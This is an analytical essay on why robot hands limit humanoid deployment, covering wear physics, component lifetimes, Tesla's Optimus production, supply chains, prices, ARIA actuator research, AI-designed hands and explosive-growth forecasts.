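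Tendons can make a hand inaccurate even before they break, because they stretch. If a 30 cm tendon stretches by 0.3%, it gets 0.9 mm longer. On a pulley with a radius of 8 mm, this turns the joint by about 6 degrees, which moves the tip of an 8 cm finger by 9 mm. Software can recalibrate the hand if the hand has sensors at the joints as well as at the motors.

Joints also wear loose. Archard's law gives the volume of material worn away as V = kFs/H, where F is the load, s is the sliding distance, H is the surface hardness, and k depends on the materials and lubrication. In a joint of size L, the sliding distance per movement scales with L and the contact area with L², so each movement wears away a depth proportional to F/L. The looseness a joint can tolerate scales with L, so the number of movements it lasts scales with L²/F. Under the same load, a joint a third of the size lasts a ninth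 as many movements. Fingers usually carry lighter loads than elbows, which partly offsets this.

Fixing one problem makes another worse. A seal keeps out dust and metal chips, but its friction against the joint masks light contact forces. A soft skin improves grip but traps the motors' heat and wears through. Higher gear ratios keep small motors cooler but make the gears easier to break when the fingers hit something, which happens frequently.

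### How long hands, gears and joints last

A robot hand that grips something every ten seconds for two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, makes 1.44 million grips in 4,000 hours of work. Published lifetimes range from far below to far above that.

| Hardware | Published life | Years of two-shift work |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA, a tendon-driven research hand | over 10,000 cycles (20 hours), no failure | at least 0.007 |
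| Harmonic drive at its rated load | 7,000 hours before 10% fail | 1.75 |
| Universal Robots arm | 35,000 hours (design life) | 8.75 |
| Zimmer two-jawed gripper | up to 30 million cycles | 21 |

The ORCA figure, from researchers at ETH Zurich in 2025, is a minimum because they stopped the test before anything broke, but it is still far short of a year's work. The other figures come from manufacturers. Surgical robots are a useful comparison because many have thin instruments with cable-driven wrists. Intuitive Surgical, the largest maker, long limited most of these instruments to 10 operations each and later raised the limit for many to between 12 and 18. The limits are this low partly because of sterilisation and patient safety, and the company also earns money from replacements.

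Gears can last much longer than 7,000 hours if they run below their rated load. If 10% of gears fail within 7,000 hours at their rated load, 77% of robots with 14 gears will have at least one failure in that time. But by the formula in Harmonic Drive's catalogue, gear life scales with the inverse cube of the average torque, so a gear working at half its rated load lasts eight times as long. That is how an arm with six such gears can have a design life of 35,000 hours. Large joints can therefore last for years if designers leave enough margin between the working load and the rated load, but fingers have little room for that margin.

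A humanoid also has many more parts that can fail than a simple machine does. Elon Musk says Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). If each part failed once in a million hours on average and any failure stopped the robot, it would stop every 100 hours on average. With four-hour repairs, a fleet of 10,000 such robots would keep 400 technicians busy at any moment. Most parts, such as covers and brackets, fail much less often, but the example shows why a humanoid needs more reliable parts than a simple machine. On an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Musk described an unreliable humanoid as a 70-kilogram robot that flops over and has to be carried out "like a body".

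### The Optimus record

Tesla has the most ambitious production plan of any Western humanoid maker, and its problems with robot hands are the best documented. Musk announced the Optimus robot in 2021, and the company showed a working prototype the next year (Gil, 2026, *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*).

In 2024 Musk publicly promised one or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025. In January 2025 he gave a target of roughly 10,000 built by the end of that year, many of them "doing useful things" (both targets are in Tangermann (2026), *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). The investor site Longport gives a lower plan for 2025 of 5,000 robots, followed by 50,000 in 2026, and cites reports that Musk dropped the 2025 target mainly because of the design of the hand. Musk said on an earnings call in autumn 2025 that the hand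 and forearm were harder to develop than all the rest of the robot, according to 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*.

In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production had risen about tenfold in a few months. Citing that report, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) says Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and that managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. If Tesla was making only a few dozen a week in the spring of 2026, it can hardly have built 10,000 in 2025.

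According to the same report, the hands were fragile, parts arrived misaligned on the assembly line, and suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla kept most of the robots for testing and data collection. Those in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and they were not the version Tesla plans to sell. Tangermann adds that the company is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building touch sensors into the hand. This seems a sensible response to wear, since a worker can replace a glove much faster than a robot's finger.

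Tesla confirmed part of this in its third-quarter report in October 2026, which said that production had begun on the high-volume line in Fremont, California, and that the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product (quoted in 胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). 易 points out that the report gave no output figure. On the earnings call, Musk said he expected deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027 and that the line would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports three reasons for the delay: the hands, durability and the AI. A Tesla engineer also mentioned concerns about the reliability of custom gears. Musk said the company had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use, and that its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects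 yet survive constant rubbing, even though they can't heal as skin does.

These admissions are more credible than the targets, because Musk has an incentive to play the problems down. They also show that problems other than hardware are holding Optimus back. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 400 robots a week, building that many would take six months to a year.

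Musk kept to the same dates at the shareholder meeting on 3 December. Nearly everything announced there was a target rather than something Tesla had delivered, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla has begun building a second Optimus factory in Austin with a much larger planned capacity, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026).

Going from 400 robots a week to 20,000 means doubling output between five and six times. Tesla doubled its output more than three times in the months up to August, but from a base small enough for existing suppliers to serve. At 20,000 robots a week, with 22 degrees of freedom in each hand, the line would need working mechanisms for 880,000 finger and wrist movements every week.

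### Robots at work elsewhere

The most detailed account of a humanoid in a factory comes from Figure, which tested its second model at BMW's plant in South Carolina. In November 2025 the company reported that over eleven months its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for over 30,000 cars. The robot had to place each part on a welding fixture to within 5 mm and complete each cycle in 84 seconds. Figure reported that more than 99% of placements per shift were correct.

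That is real work, but 1,250 hours is less than a third of a two-shift year, and 90,000 parts is about 6% of the 1.44 million grips. At 84 seconds each, 30,000 cars account for only 700 of the hours. Figure said the forearm failed most often because it packed a wrist with three degrees of freedom, cables and electronics into a small space that was hard to cool. For the next model, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. The main weakness was therefore wiring and heat, which a redesign can improve, rather than a lack of strength.

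Agility's Digit does a simpler job, moving plastic crates at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. By November 2025, after about 17 months of commercial work, it had moved more than 100,000 crates. That averages fewer than 300 per working day, which a person moving one a minute would finish in five hours. Agility didn't publish a comparison with human workers, and the average may reflect how much work the site had for the robots rather than how fast they can move crates.

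UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, has given one of the few direct comparisons between humanoids and human workers. Early in 2026 it told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It hoped to reach 80% by 2027. Since robots can work longer hours than people, even the current model could be profitable to use if it is cheap and reliable.

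Unitree, another Chinese company, said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but mostly for research and education, so large shipments are weak evidence of durability in a factory. Boston Dynamics has been more cautious about dates. Hyundai, which owns it, announced in January 2026 that Atlas would start sorting parts for Hyundai's car assembly lines in 2028 and assembling components by 2030. Lambert nevertheless thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla.

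None of these companies has published failure rates for a large fleet of fingered hands in regular production. In *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, Wang (2026) says the price of such hands is a smaller challenge than proving that they can do industrial tasks reliably and at a competitive cost.

### Magnets, screws and gears

Making a million humanoids a year, the planned capacity of Tesla's first line, would also strain the supply of some components. The table gives rough requirements, assuming each robot has 28 body actuators, half rotary and half linear, as in the Optimus design Tesla showed in 2022.

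| Component | Output now | Needed for a million humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnets | about 250,000 tonnes a year | 2,000–4,000 tonnes |
| Precision reducers | about 3.4 million a year in robot arms | 14 million |
| Planetary roller screws | no reliable public count | 14 million |
| Ordinary bearings | tens of billions a year | perhaps 100 million |

The magnet requirement is based on 2 to 4 kg per robot, the usual range in analysts' estimates, and comes to only 1 or 2% of world output. The difficulty is that China makes over 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for magnets containing certain heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, which help a magnet keep its strength when hot. Musk said that month that the controls were affecting Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. MP Materials, an American producer,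 plans to make 10,000 tonnes a year by about 2028, which would be enough for at least 2.5 million humanoids a year if none went to other industries.

The figure for reducers comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 570,000 robot arms built in 2025, at six joints each. A million humanoids would need about four times as many reducers. Harmonic drives need careful machining and heat treatment, but several Chinese and Japanese companies already make them in large numbers.

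Roller screws are further from mass production. Suppose grinding the threads on one screw, its nut and its rollers takes two hours of machine time. Fourteen million sets would then occupy 4,000 grinding machines for 7,000 hours each. At $1 million per machine, that is $4 billion, or $4,000 for each robot built in the first year, and much less per robot when spread over several years of production. The money is available, but the few companies that make such precise grinders could not deliver thousands at once. Robot makers can also avoid roller screws, as Unitree does by using rotary joints with ordinary planetary gears in its humanoids.

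Robots assembled outside China usually still depend on Chinese parts. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building an arm like Universal Robots' UR5e costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, and finds that components labelled "Made in USA" still rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials. It also argues that nearby suppliers speed up design. The drone maker DJI could get parts from factories in Shenzhen within hours, while its American rival GoPro needed several weeks for each new version. A company fixing a fragile finger joint gains more from this speed than from cheap labour.

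For explosive growth, though, it matters less which country has the suppliers than whether any country does. SemiAnalysis describes a factory in Guangdong where the robot maker KUKA uses robots to build robots. The factory made one every half hour, and a director expected it to reach one a minute. At that rate, running without a break, it would make about 525,000 a year, nearly as many arms as the whole world built in 2025. But these are conventional arms, which are much easier to assemble than hands.

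### How fast prices are falling

Prices have fallen quickly in China. Unitree sold its full-size H1 humanoid for about $90,000 in 2023, the smaller G1 from $16,000 in 2024, and the still smaller R1 from $5,900 in 2025. Much of that drop comes from selling smaller, simpler robots, and the basic G1 and R1 have no fingered hands. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that competition has halved the cost of hands, though the cost of high-precision components has been harder to reduce.

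Optimus will probably be more expensive. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the robot's manufacturing cost is approaching the expected cost of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with a starting price of $29,990. The market researcher TrendForce, which 박 cites, expects hands to make up 20 to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run. The pair would cost $6,000 to $9,000 on a $30,000 robot.

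An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as an industry makes more of it. The cost per unit is C = C₁x^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is the total number made so far, so each doubling of x cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). That fraction has been around 20% for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. If humanoids followed the same curve, increasing the total made from 20,000 to 1.28 million would take six doublings and cut the cost per robot by about 74%.

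No good measurement of this kind exists yet for humanoids or their hands. The models change too quickly for a like-for-like comparison, and a price war can lower prices by reducing profits, without lowering production costs. When a company redesigns a hand, its experience with the old one may not fully carry over.

A hand's price also matters less than its lifetime at present. Two $6,500 hands that last 1,000 hours cost $13 for each hour of work, not counting the labour to replace them. Halving their price would save $6.50 an hour, while making them last 10,000 hours would save $11.70. A factory might therefore do better with a more expensive hand that lasts longer, or with a $500 gripper where the task allows it.

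### What money can change

The best neodymium magnets already store over 80% of the magnetic energy their material could theoretically hold, so better processing can't make them much stronger. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but produce only about a third of the field of neodymium magnets, so a motor that uses them is much weaker unless extra iron concentrates the field. Losing access to rare earths would make robots heavier and would affect their fingers most.

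Friction and fatigue are physical limits too, but they don't set a fixed lifetime for a robot's parts. Harder surfaces and better lubricants can reduce the wear coefficient k by a large factor, and a finger's short life matters less if the robot can swap a worn one in minutes. Shortages of reducers, screws and magnet factories are ordinary industrial problems. Investors could ease most of them in a few years if they expected enough orders, though new mines often take more than a decade to develop.

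Proving that a hand lasts is harder to speed up by spending more money. A company can run 1,000 hands at once and find the early failures within days, but wear that appears only after 10,000 hours of use takes nearly 14 months to find, even if the hands run continuously. Engineers shorten such tests by using heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then have to judge whether the parts failed as they would have in normal use.

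## Whether AI research could remove the hardware limits quickly

Inference Magazine argues that the need for physical testing would delay improvements in robot hardware. An AI that improves AI software can check each change entirely inside a computer, but checking a new actuator or touch sensor requires making the material, building the part and using it until it wears out. If a hand has to last 10,000 hours, testing it takes about as long for an AI as for a person. AI can suggest materials, but the models that do so learn from real experiments. The magazine therefore expects that very good AI would still need some rounds of building and testing, though fewer, and that prototyping would set the pace.

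As the magazine acknowledges, the answer depends mainly on how good simulations of physics can get. If a simulator could predict how a new arrangement of magnets in a shoulder joint would trade off weight, durability and ease of manufacture, hardware research would require mostly thinking rather than physical testing.

### The inventions on ARIA's list

Inference Magazine uses Read's programme at ARIA as a guide to what is missing. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* lists 26 funded teams and a budget of £94 million. *Robot Actuators* (Gudipat and Read, 2025) describes what the eight actuator teams want to build. The table covers these actuators as well as the touch sensors and design tools. Its last two columns are estimates based on how each device works.

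| Invention wanted | What simulation could settle | What needs building and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-joint motor driven by surface tension (Sangtera) | electrode layout, torque | leaks, failing insulation |
| Precise air muscle (Stellar Advanced Concepts) | braid angles, force | friction, worn threads |
| Stronger HASEL pouches (Artimus) | pouch shape, finger movement | new films, electrical breakdown |
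| Rubber-film muscle at lower voltage (Pliantics) | geometry, electric field | flaws in the film, fatigue |
| Muscle made of rubber microfibres (Elysium) | force of a bundle | making uniform fibre, fatigue |
| Small linear motor with a magnetic transmission (Wavedrives) | magnetic force, heat | tolerances, bearing wear |
| Electric drive with muscle-like force and speed (Createc) | force, speed, efficiency | friction, shocks |
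| Clutches that share a few motors among many joints (UPWARD) | timing, control | clutch wear, dust |
| Touch-sensitive skin (several teams) | sensor spacing, signal processing | abrasion, drift, wiring |
| Automated design and faster simulators (several teams) | almost everything | comparing predictions with real hands |

ARIA now lists the air-muscle project as closed and the other 25 as active.

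Sangtera's device would make the biggest difference if it works as hoped. Gudipat and Read say its torque density is hundreds of times that of traditional actuators. A 20-gram electric motor needs gearing of about 110:1 to drive a strong finger, so an actuator of the same weight with 110 times the torque could drive the finger without gears.

The Artimus project has run into both kinds of delay. Its partners at the University of Bristol simulate a finger before anyone builds it. In ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025), Efi Psomopoulou of Bristol says that turning the design file into a working simulation took longer than expected because of the conversions and adjustments involved. AI could probably do that work. Nicholas Kellaris of Artimus says that the pouches mostly use films optimised for capacitors, and that purpose-made films could work much better. Researchers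 would still have to make those films and test their durability.

Even so, ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* reports that Artimus has increased its actuators' force per unit of weight tenfold since the project began. A small team can evidently improve a young technology quickly. However, ARIA gives no figures for stroke or lifetime, and some manufacturing steps are still slow.

### A new finger actuator, step by step

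Suppose a team wants to develop an electrostatic actuator for one finger joint, using an existing film. The times below are rough estimates. Each prototype round takes four weeks to obtain materials, build and measure, plus two weeks of planning and analysis. The first life test reveals a fault, and the actuator passes the second.

| Step | Weeks with human researchers | Weeks if thinking takes no time |
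|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 | 0 |
| Simulation | 6 | 1 |
| Three rounds of prototypes | 18 | 12 |
| Two life tests of a million cycles | 6 | 4 |
| Tooling and trial production | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 58 | 33 |

If thinking were instant, the project would be 1.8 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, removing it speeds the project up by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Here p is 43%. A tenfold speed-up would require p to be 90%.

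The life test is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A million cycles take 11.6 days at one cycle per second. A hand working two shifts a day makes 1.44 million grips a year, so a million cycles represent only about eight months of use. Testing for ten million cycles, or seven years of such work, would add 15 weeks to each test.

The number of prototype rounds matters more. If the team also had to invent the film, it might need 20 rounds instead of three, which would add 68 weeks even if the thinking took no time. Better simulation would help most here, by eliminating rounds.

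### Building more and testing harder

A team with more money could build all three prototypes at once and run both life tests side by side, which would cut the project from 33 weeks to 23. If it also made the first few thousand units with 3D printers and machine tools instead of waiting for moulds, tooling might take four weeks instead of 16, and the whole project 11, about five times as fast as the original 58 weeks. But the second prototype is usually better because of what the team learned from the first, so a team that builds them all at once has to make good guesses about the later designs without those lessons.

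Prototypes of whole hands are already cheap. *ISyHand* (Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand that uses about $1,300 of materials and takes less than four hours to assemble. Materials for a hundred variants would cost $130,000, and ten people could assemble them in a week. However, the hand uses off-the-shelf motors, and prototypes of a new actuator would cost more.

Testing many copies at once shows how often a part fails. If a fraction R of hands would survive a given test, the chance that all n tested hands survive is Rⁿ. If 230 hands all pass, the makers can be 90% confident that at least 99% of such hands would pass.

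Testing parts under heavier loads makes late wear appear sooner. By the inverse-cube rule for harmonic drives, doubling the torque shortens a 10,000-hour test to 1,250 hours, or 52 days of continuous running. Engineers can rely on this rule because they know how such gears fail. Nobody knows the exponent for a new film. If it were two instead of three, the same 52 days would represent only 5,000 hours of normal use. Measuring the exponent requires tests at several loads, including slow tests near the normal load, so heavier-load testing saves the least time for the first product made from a new material.

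Touch sensors have a similar problem. Hussein of Touchlab told ARIA that a sensor can do well in a controlled experiment but still wear out too quickly, give inconsistent readings or be hard to integrate.

### What AI has designed so far

Two recent projects used AI to design robot hands. *House of Dextra* (Fay, Djapri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for the best combination of finger number, finger length, fingertip and palm layout. It first trains one controller on thousands of simulated hands, then uses it to judge 2,000 new designs without training a controller for each from scratch. The best design had three fingers spaced evenly around a circle. The team built this hand and tested whether it could turn 17 unfamiliar objects without cameras or touch sensors. It turned 15 of them, while a humanlike hand designed for comparison turned three.

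The process took about 21 hours for one hand: 12 for 3D printing, 6.5 for the algorithm, 2 for transferring the controller to the real hand and less than one for assembly. Even with an instant algorithm, it would have taken nearly 15 hours. This fits the magazine's argument that physical work limits the pace, but the process is still fast enough to produce a new hand every day. Fay and colleagues achieved this speed with off-the-shelf motors and pre-designed parts, and acknowledge that their system leaves out materials and actuation. The system also optimised each hand for a single task.

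Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave more of the work to AI in *Task2Hand*. Between July and September 2026, a general-purpose coding agent wrote all the models, tests and training software for a hand that turns objects in its grasp. The agent went through 74 candidate designs. Quick checks, such as whether the fingers collide, rejected bad designs before the agent spent hours training a controller. The final hand has 16 driven joints. In simulation, it turned a six-sided prism to the right angle in 45.6% of attempts, compared with 37.3% for the LEAP hand, a common research design. The success rates with a cylinder were 70.8% for the new hand and 51.6% for the LEAP hand.

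The comparison favours the new hand, because the agent had revised it for exactly this task. The agent also needed a person to choose what to try next. When it worked entirely alone, none of its designs could turn the object well in both directions. Wang and colleagues evaluated the hand only in simulation, and their model leaves out backlash, overheating motors and manufacturing errors, which are among the main reasons real hands fail.

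Both projects suggest that AI can already speed up choosing a hand's shape. This would help with faults like the gripper that was too wide for a shirt sleeve. Neither tests whether AI can invent a better finger motor or a skin that lasts.

### Motors have improved by about 3% a year

Actuators have improved slowly. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) gathered more than a century of data on energy technologies and found that the power of electric motors, per kilogram and per litre, rose by about 2.6% a year. Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year. A later analysis of 28 technologies, which Barry, Triulzi and Magee reproduce in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), ranks electric motors last at 3.1%, just behind milling machines at 3.4%. At 3.1% a year, performance takes 22 years to double and 74 to rise tenfold.

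In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) attribute such differences partly to how strongly a product's parts affect one another. A chip designer can often improve one block without changing the rest. In a finger actuator, more current produces more heat, and the metal that may be needed to carry it away makes the finger heavier. Part of the difficulty is working out the design, however, and an AI that could simulate the magnets, gears, heat and skin together could adjust them all at once. It might therefore speed up motor design more than the historical record suggests.

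If progress depends on how many design projects engineers complete, the speed-ups in the worked example roughly indicate how much AI could speed it up. Instant thinking alone would shorten the doubling time from 22 years to about 13. Adding parallel prototypes and quick tooling would shorten it to about four years. Larger budgets could shorten it further, since many teams can work at the same time.

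A new type of actuator might also suddenly outperform motors, as Sangtera hopes, but Koh and Magee found no sudden jumps even when one energy technology displaced another. Their data end in 2005, however, and cover no period in which AI did the research. They also measure power, which large motors already have plenty of, whereas fingers need torque and durability. Even a modest gain in torque can help fingers because it allows lower gear ratios.

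### Who would do the experiments?

Robots can do some laboratory work, mostly the repetitive kind. Leonard Skeggs's AutoAnalyzer let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour in 1957, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a newer approach at Medra AI, a Californian start-up that uses ordinary factory arms to operate instruments made for people. Its founder, Michelle Lee, says an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and a normal one $2,000, so a robot that can use the normal one has a clear advantage.

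Lee plans to switch to humanoids in about three years, but thinks full human dexterity is five to ten years away. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, called the plan "science fiction" because laboratory work involves so many delicate objects.

A life test needs much less dexterity than mouse surgery, the magazine's main example. A simple rig can bend a robot finger a million times and record when it breaks. Assembling an unfamiliar prototype and finding out why it leaks are harder to automate. Robots would need better hands to take over the work of developing better hands, but people can do that work under an AI's direction until then. The ISyHand takes four hours to assemble, so assembling 1,000 such hands a week would take about 100 people. A shortage of technicians is therefore unlikely to hold up a well-funded programme, though making new materials would take more specialised staff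 and equipment.

### Are the inventions necessary?

Better control could make some of this research unnecessary. Nautilus reports that after Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Holson's household tasks with cameras and simple grippers, he suggested that useful manipulation might be "a data collection problem—not an invention problem". Nathan Lepora, a Bristol roboticist who works on touch and receives ARIA funding, told the magazine that relying entirely on vision "is not a safe bet" because the returns may diminish.

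Robots with grippers can start on the tasks that suit them before that dispute is settled, while laboratories work on better fingers. A slow life test then delays only the jobs that need the part being tested, such as fitting small connectors or replacing a hidden seal. The delay matters less if people remain available to do those jobs in the meantime.

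## How robot hardware enters forecasts of explosive growth

Some forecasts rely on people to do what robots can't. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough May 2025 research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with a stage that needs no new robots. In this stage, AI monitors workers through their phones' cameras and microphones, advises each of them in real time, and coordinates whole factories and building sites.

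Davidson and Hadshar multiply several gains to estimate what this could achieve. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double each worker's output. Top firms are about three times as productive as average ones, so better organisation might triple output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into manual work, doubling the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round down to ten.

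A tenfold increase looks too high. Binder's essay is based on a longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and the third post estimates a much smaller gain from better-run plants. It cites US government data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and assumes AI could close only a third of the spread. That makes the gain nearer 20% than threefold. Office workers also couldn't double the manual workforce, because manual workers outnumber them in most of the world, and extra workers need extra machines. Still, even doubling output would help, and this stage puts people under AI direction in the jobs that robot hands do worst.

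### Forethought's doubling time

The second stage begins when robots can replace human labour entirely. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a stock of robots would then take to double with today's physical technology and plentiful AI.

Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value added. (The note prints billions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, it would match the existing stock in 5.4/2.6, or 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar then make some corrections:

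- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little.
- Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots will probably cost less, but they aren't free.
- Automated factories can run day and night, which should more than make up for the cost of labour.
- Very capable AI management might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four.

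They conclude that the first doublings would take about a year or less. But the estimate covers only manufacturing. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to double too. Power stations also need far more capital than factories for each dollar of output.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this calculation is too simple. A robot's price today includes only a small yearly share of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years, but the factory must pay for a copy of itself in one, this part of the price rises tenfold. Doubling the number of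 robots in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers might halve it, to about a year.

They give this second method less weight. Their headline estimate is one year, but in their final summary they write that initial doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades."

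The payback method explicitly assumes that robots can do every physical task as well as a person, at the price of today's robots, though no company sells such a machine.

A slow start would also slow later growth in this forecast, because Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. The total is 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) years, so growth would reach its physical limits within six years. If poor hardware made the first three doublings take three years each, reaching those limits would take up to 18 years.

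### Binder's input-output tables

Binder's method includes the mines and power stations. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and 398 of them fit the calculation. For each industry, *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the materials it uses up, the equipment it holds and the equipment that wears out, per dollar of yearly output. If the economy reinvests everything and all its industries grow at the same rate g, then

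x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry, Ax is the materials they use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed for growth. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the largest g. The doubling time is then 0.69/g.

A one-industry version shows how this works, with numbers chosen to match Binder's result. Suppose a dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of equipment, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment. The remaining 45 cents buys new equipment, so output grows at a rate of 0.45/0.80, or 56% a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles every 1.2 years.

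In Binder's full calculation, the doubling time in years depends on how intensively factories run and what robots and computing cost:

| Cost of replacing workers | Plants run as they do now | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| $30,000 robots, computing at the central estimate | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times more | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

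Poorer ores, the need to replace fossil fuels, and construction delays lengthen the round-the-clock doubling time from 0.88 to 1.2 years. If people also consumed a little under half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest, the economy would double about every 2.2 years.

In the table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips slows growth substantially, although Binder's essay says the effect would not be significant. At present working hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, so output would grow about 27-fold over a decade instead of 270-fold. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, so Binder's broader conclusion holds.

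Robots matter less than one might expect because robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

### What the calculation assumes about robots

The model assumes that one $30,000 robot replaces about four workers who each earn $70,000 a year, which requires the robot to work as fast as a person for nearly all of the year's 8,760 hours. The price is optimistic for now, because the parts for one humanoid typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. But even the top of that range is well within the tenfold case.

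The calculation doesn't include dexterity. The first post says that current robots may lack it, but that advanced AI could solve the problem straightforwardly. In the comments on that post, Binder adds that the model assumes the research needed to create robotic workers "has been done". The model therefore assumes no new technology except what is needed to automate labour.

This strengthens the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument, that the forecasts assume the shortfall is gone. Binder argues that existing hardware is good enough, but the argument rests on teleoperation and split hooks. The input-output tables show how fast an economy could grow if robots could do the work, but contain no evidence on whether they can. Vasco Grilo makes a similar criticism when introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analyses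 show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood."

### When does a robot pay for itself?

A robot's payback time can depend heavily on its performance. In an illustrative case, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work, which is also Binder's figure. If the robot works at 30% of human speed and is out of action 30% of the time, it replaces $9 of labour per hour of operation, or $6.30 per hour once downtime is included. Payback then takes 6.5 months.

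Hands that wear out make a bigger difference:

| Robot | Net earnings per calendar hour | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, never stops | $30.00 | 6 weeks |
| 30% of human speed, 70% uptime | $6.30 | 6.5 months |
| Same, with $500 of grippers per 1,000 operating hours | $5.95 | 6.9 months |
| Same, with $6,000 of hands per 1,000 operating hours | $2.10 | 1.6 years |
| Same, with $6,000 of hands per 500 operating hours | −$2.10 | never |

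At this speed, a $6,000 set of hands has to last 667 hours to earn back its price. Without published failure rates, nobody outside the companies knows which row describes a factory robot today. The answer depends heavily on the task because, as the gripper row shows, replacements add little to the cost of a robot that can do its job with cheap jaws.

The table leaves out electricity, computing and repair work. It also uses today's prices, which include the wages of the people who make the hands. If robots made the hands, a set might cost much less than $6,000, and the last row might turn positive.

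### Why payback is not doubling time

In Binder's calculation, a robot earns back its $30,000 cost in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double. Building more robots requires motors, steel and electricity, and the industries that produce them take longer than six weeks to double their output.

The stock of robots can also grow faster than payback would suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would invest heavily in robots that returned 200% a year, so the stock could grow as fast as factories could build them. Humanoid production already shows this on a small scale. Epoch AI estimates that it has been doubling every six months, although most of the robots do little useful work and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

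Payback is better evidence of whether companies will keep buying robots once the novelty wears off. If the last row of the table describes the best available hands, buyers will use grippers or keep employing people, and robots with fingered hands will not spread even if factories could make them in large numbers.

### Slow robots and idle machines

Binder's tenfold case is a useful test of expensive robots. It doesn't test what happens when slow robots keep other machinery waiting.

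The robot in the example does 21% of the work of one that runs at human speed without stopping (30% × 70%). If a factory makes up the difference by buying more robots and keeps its other machines busy, robot labour costs 4.8 times as much. If computing costs rise by the same factor, interpolating in the last column of Binder's table gives a doubling time of about nine months instead of six and a half.

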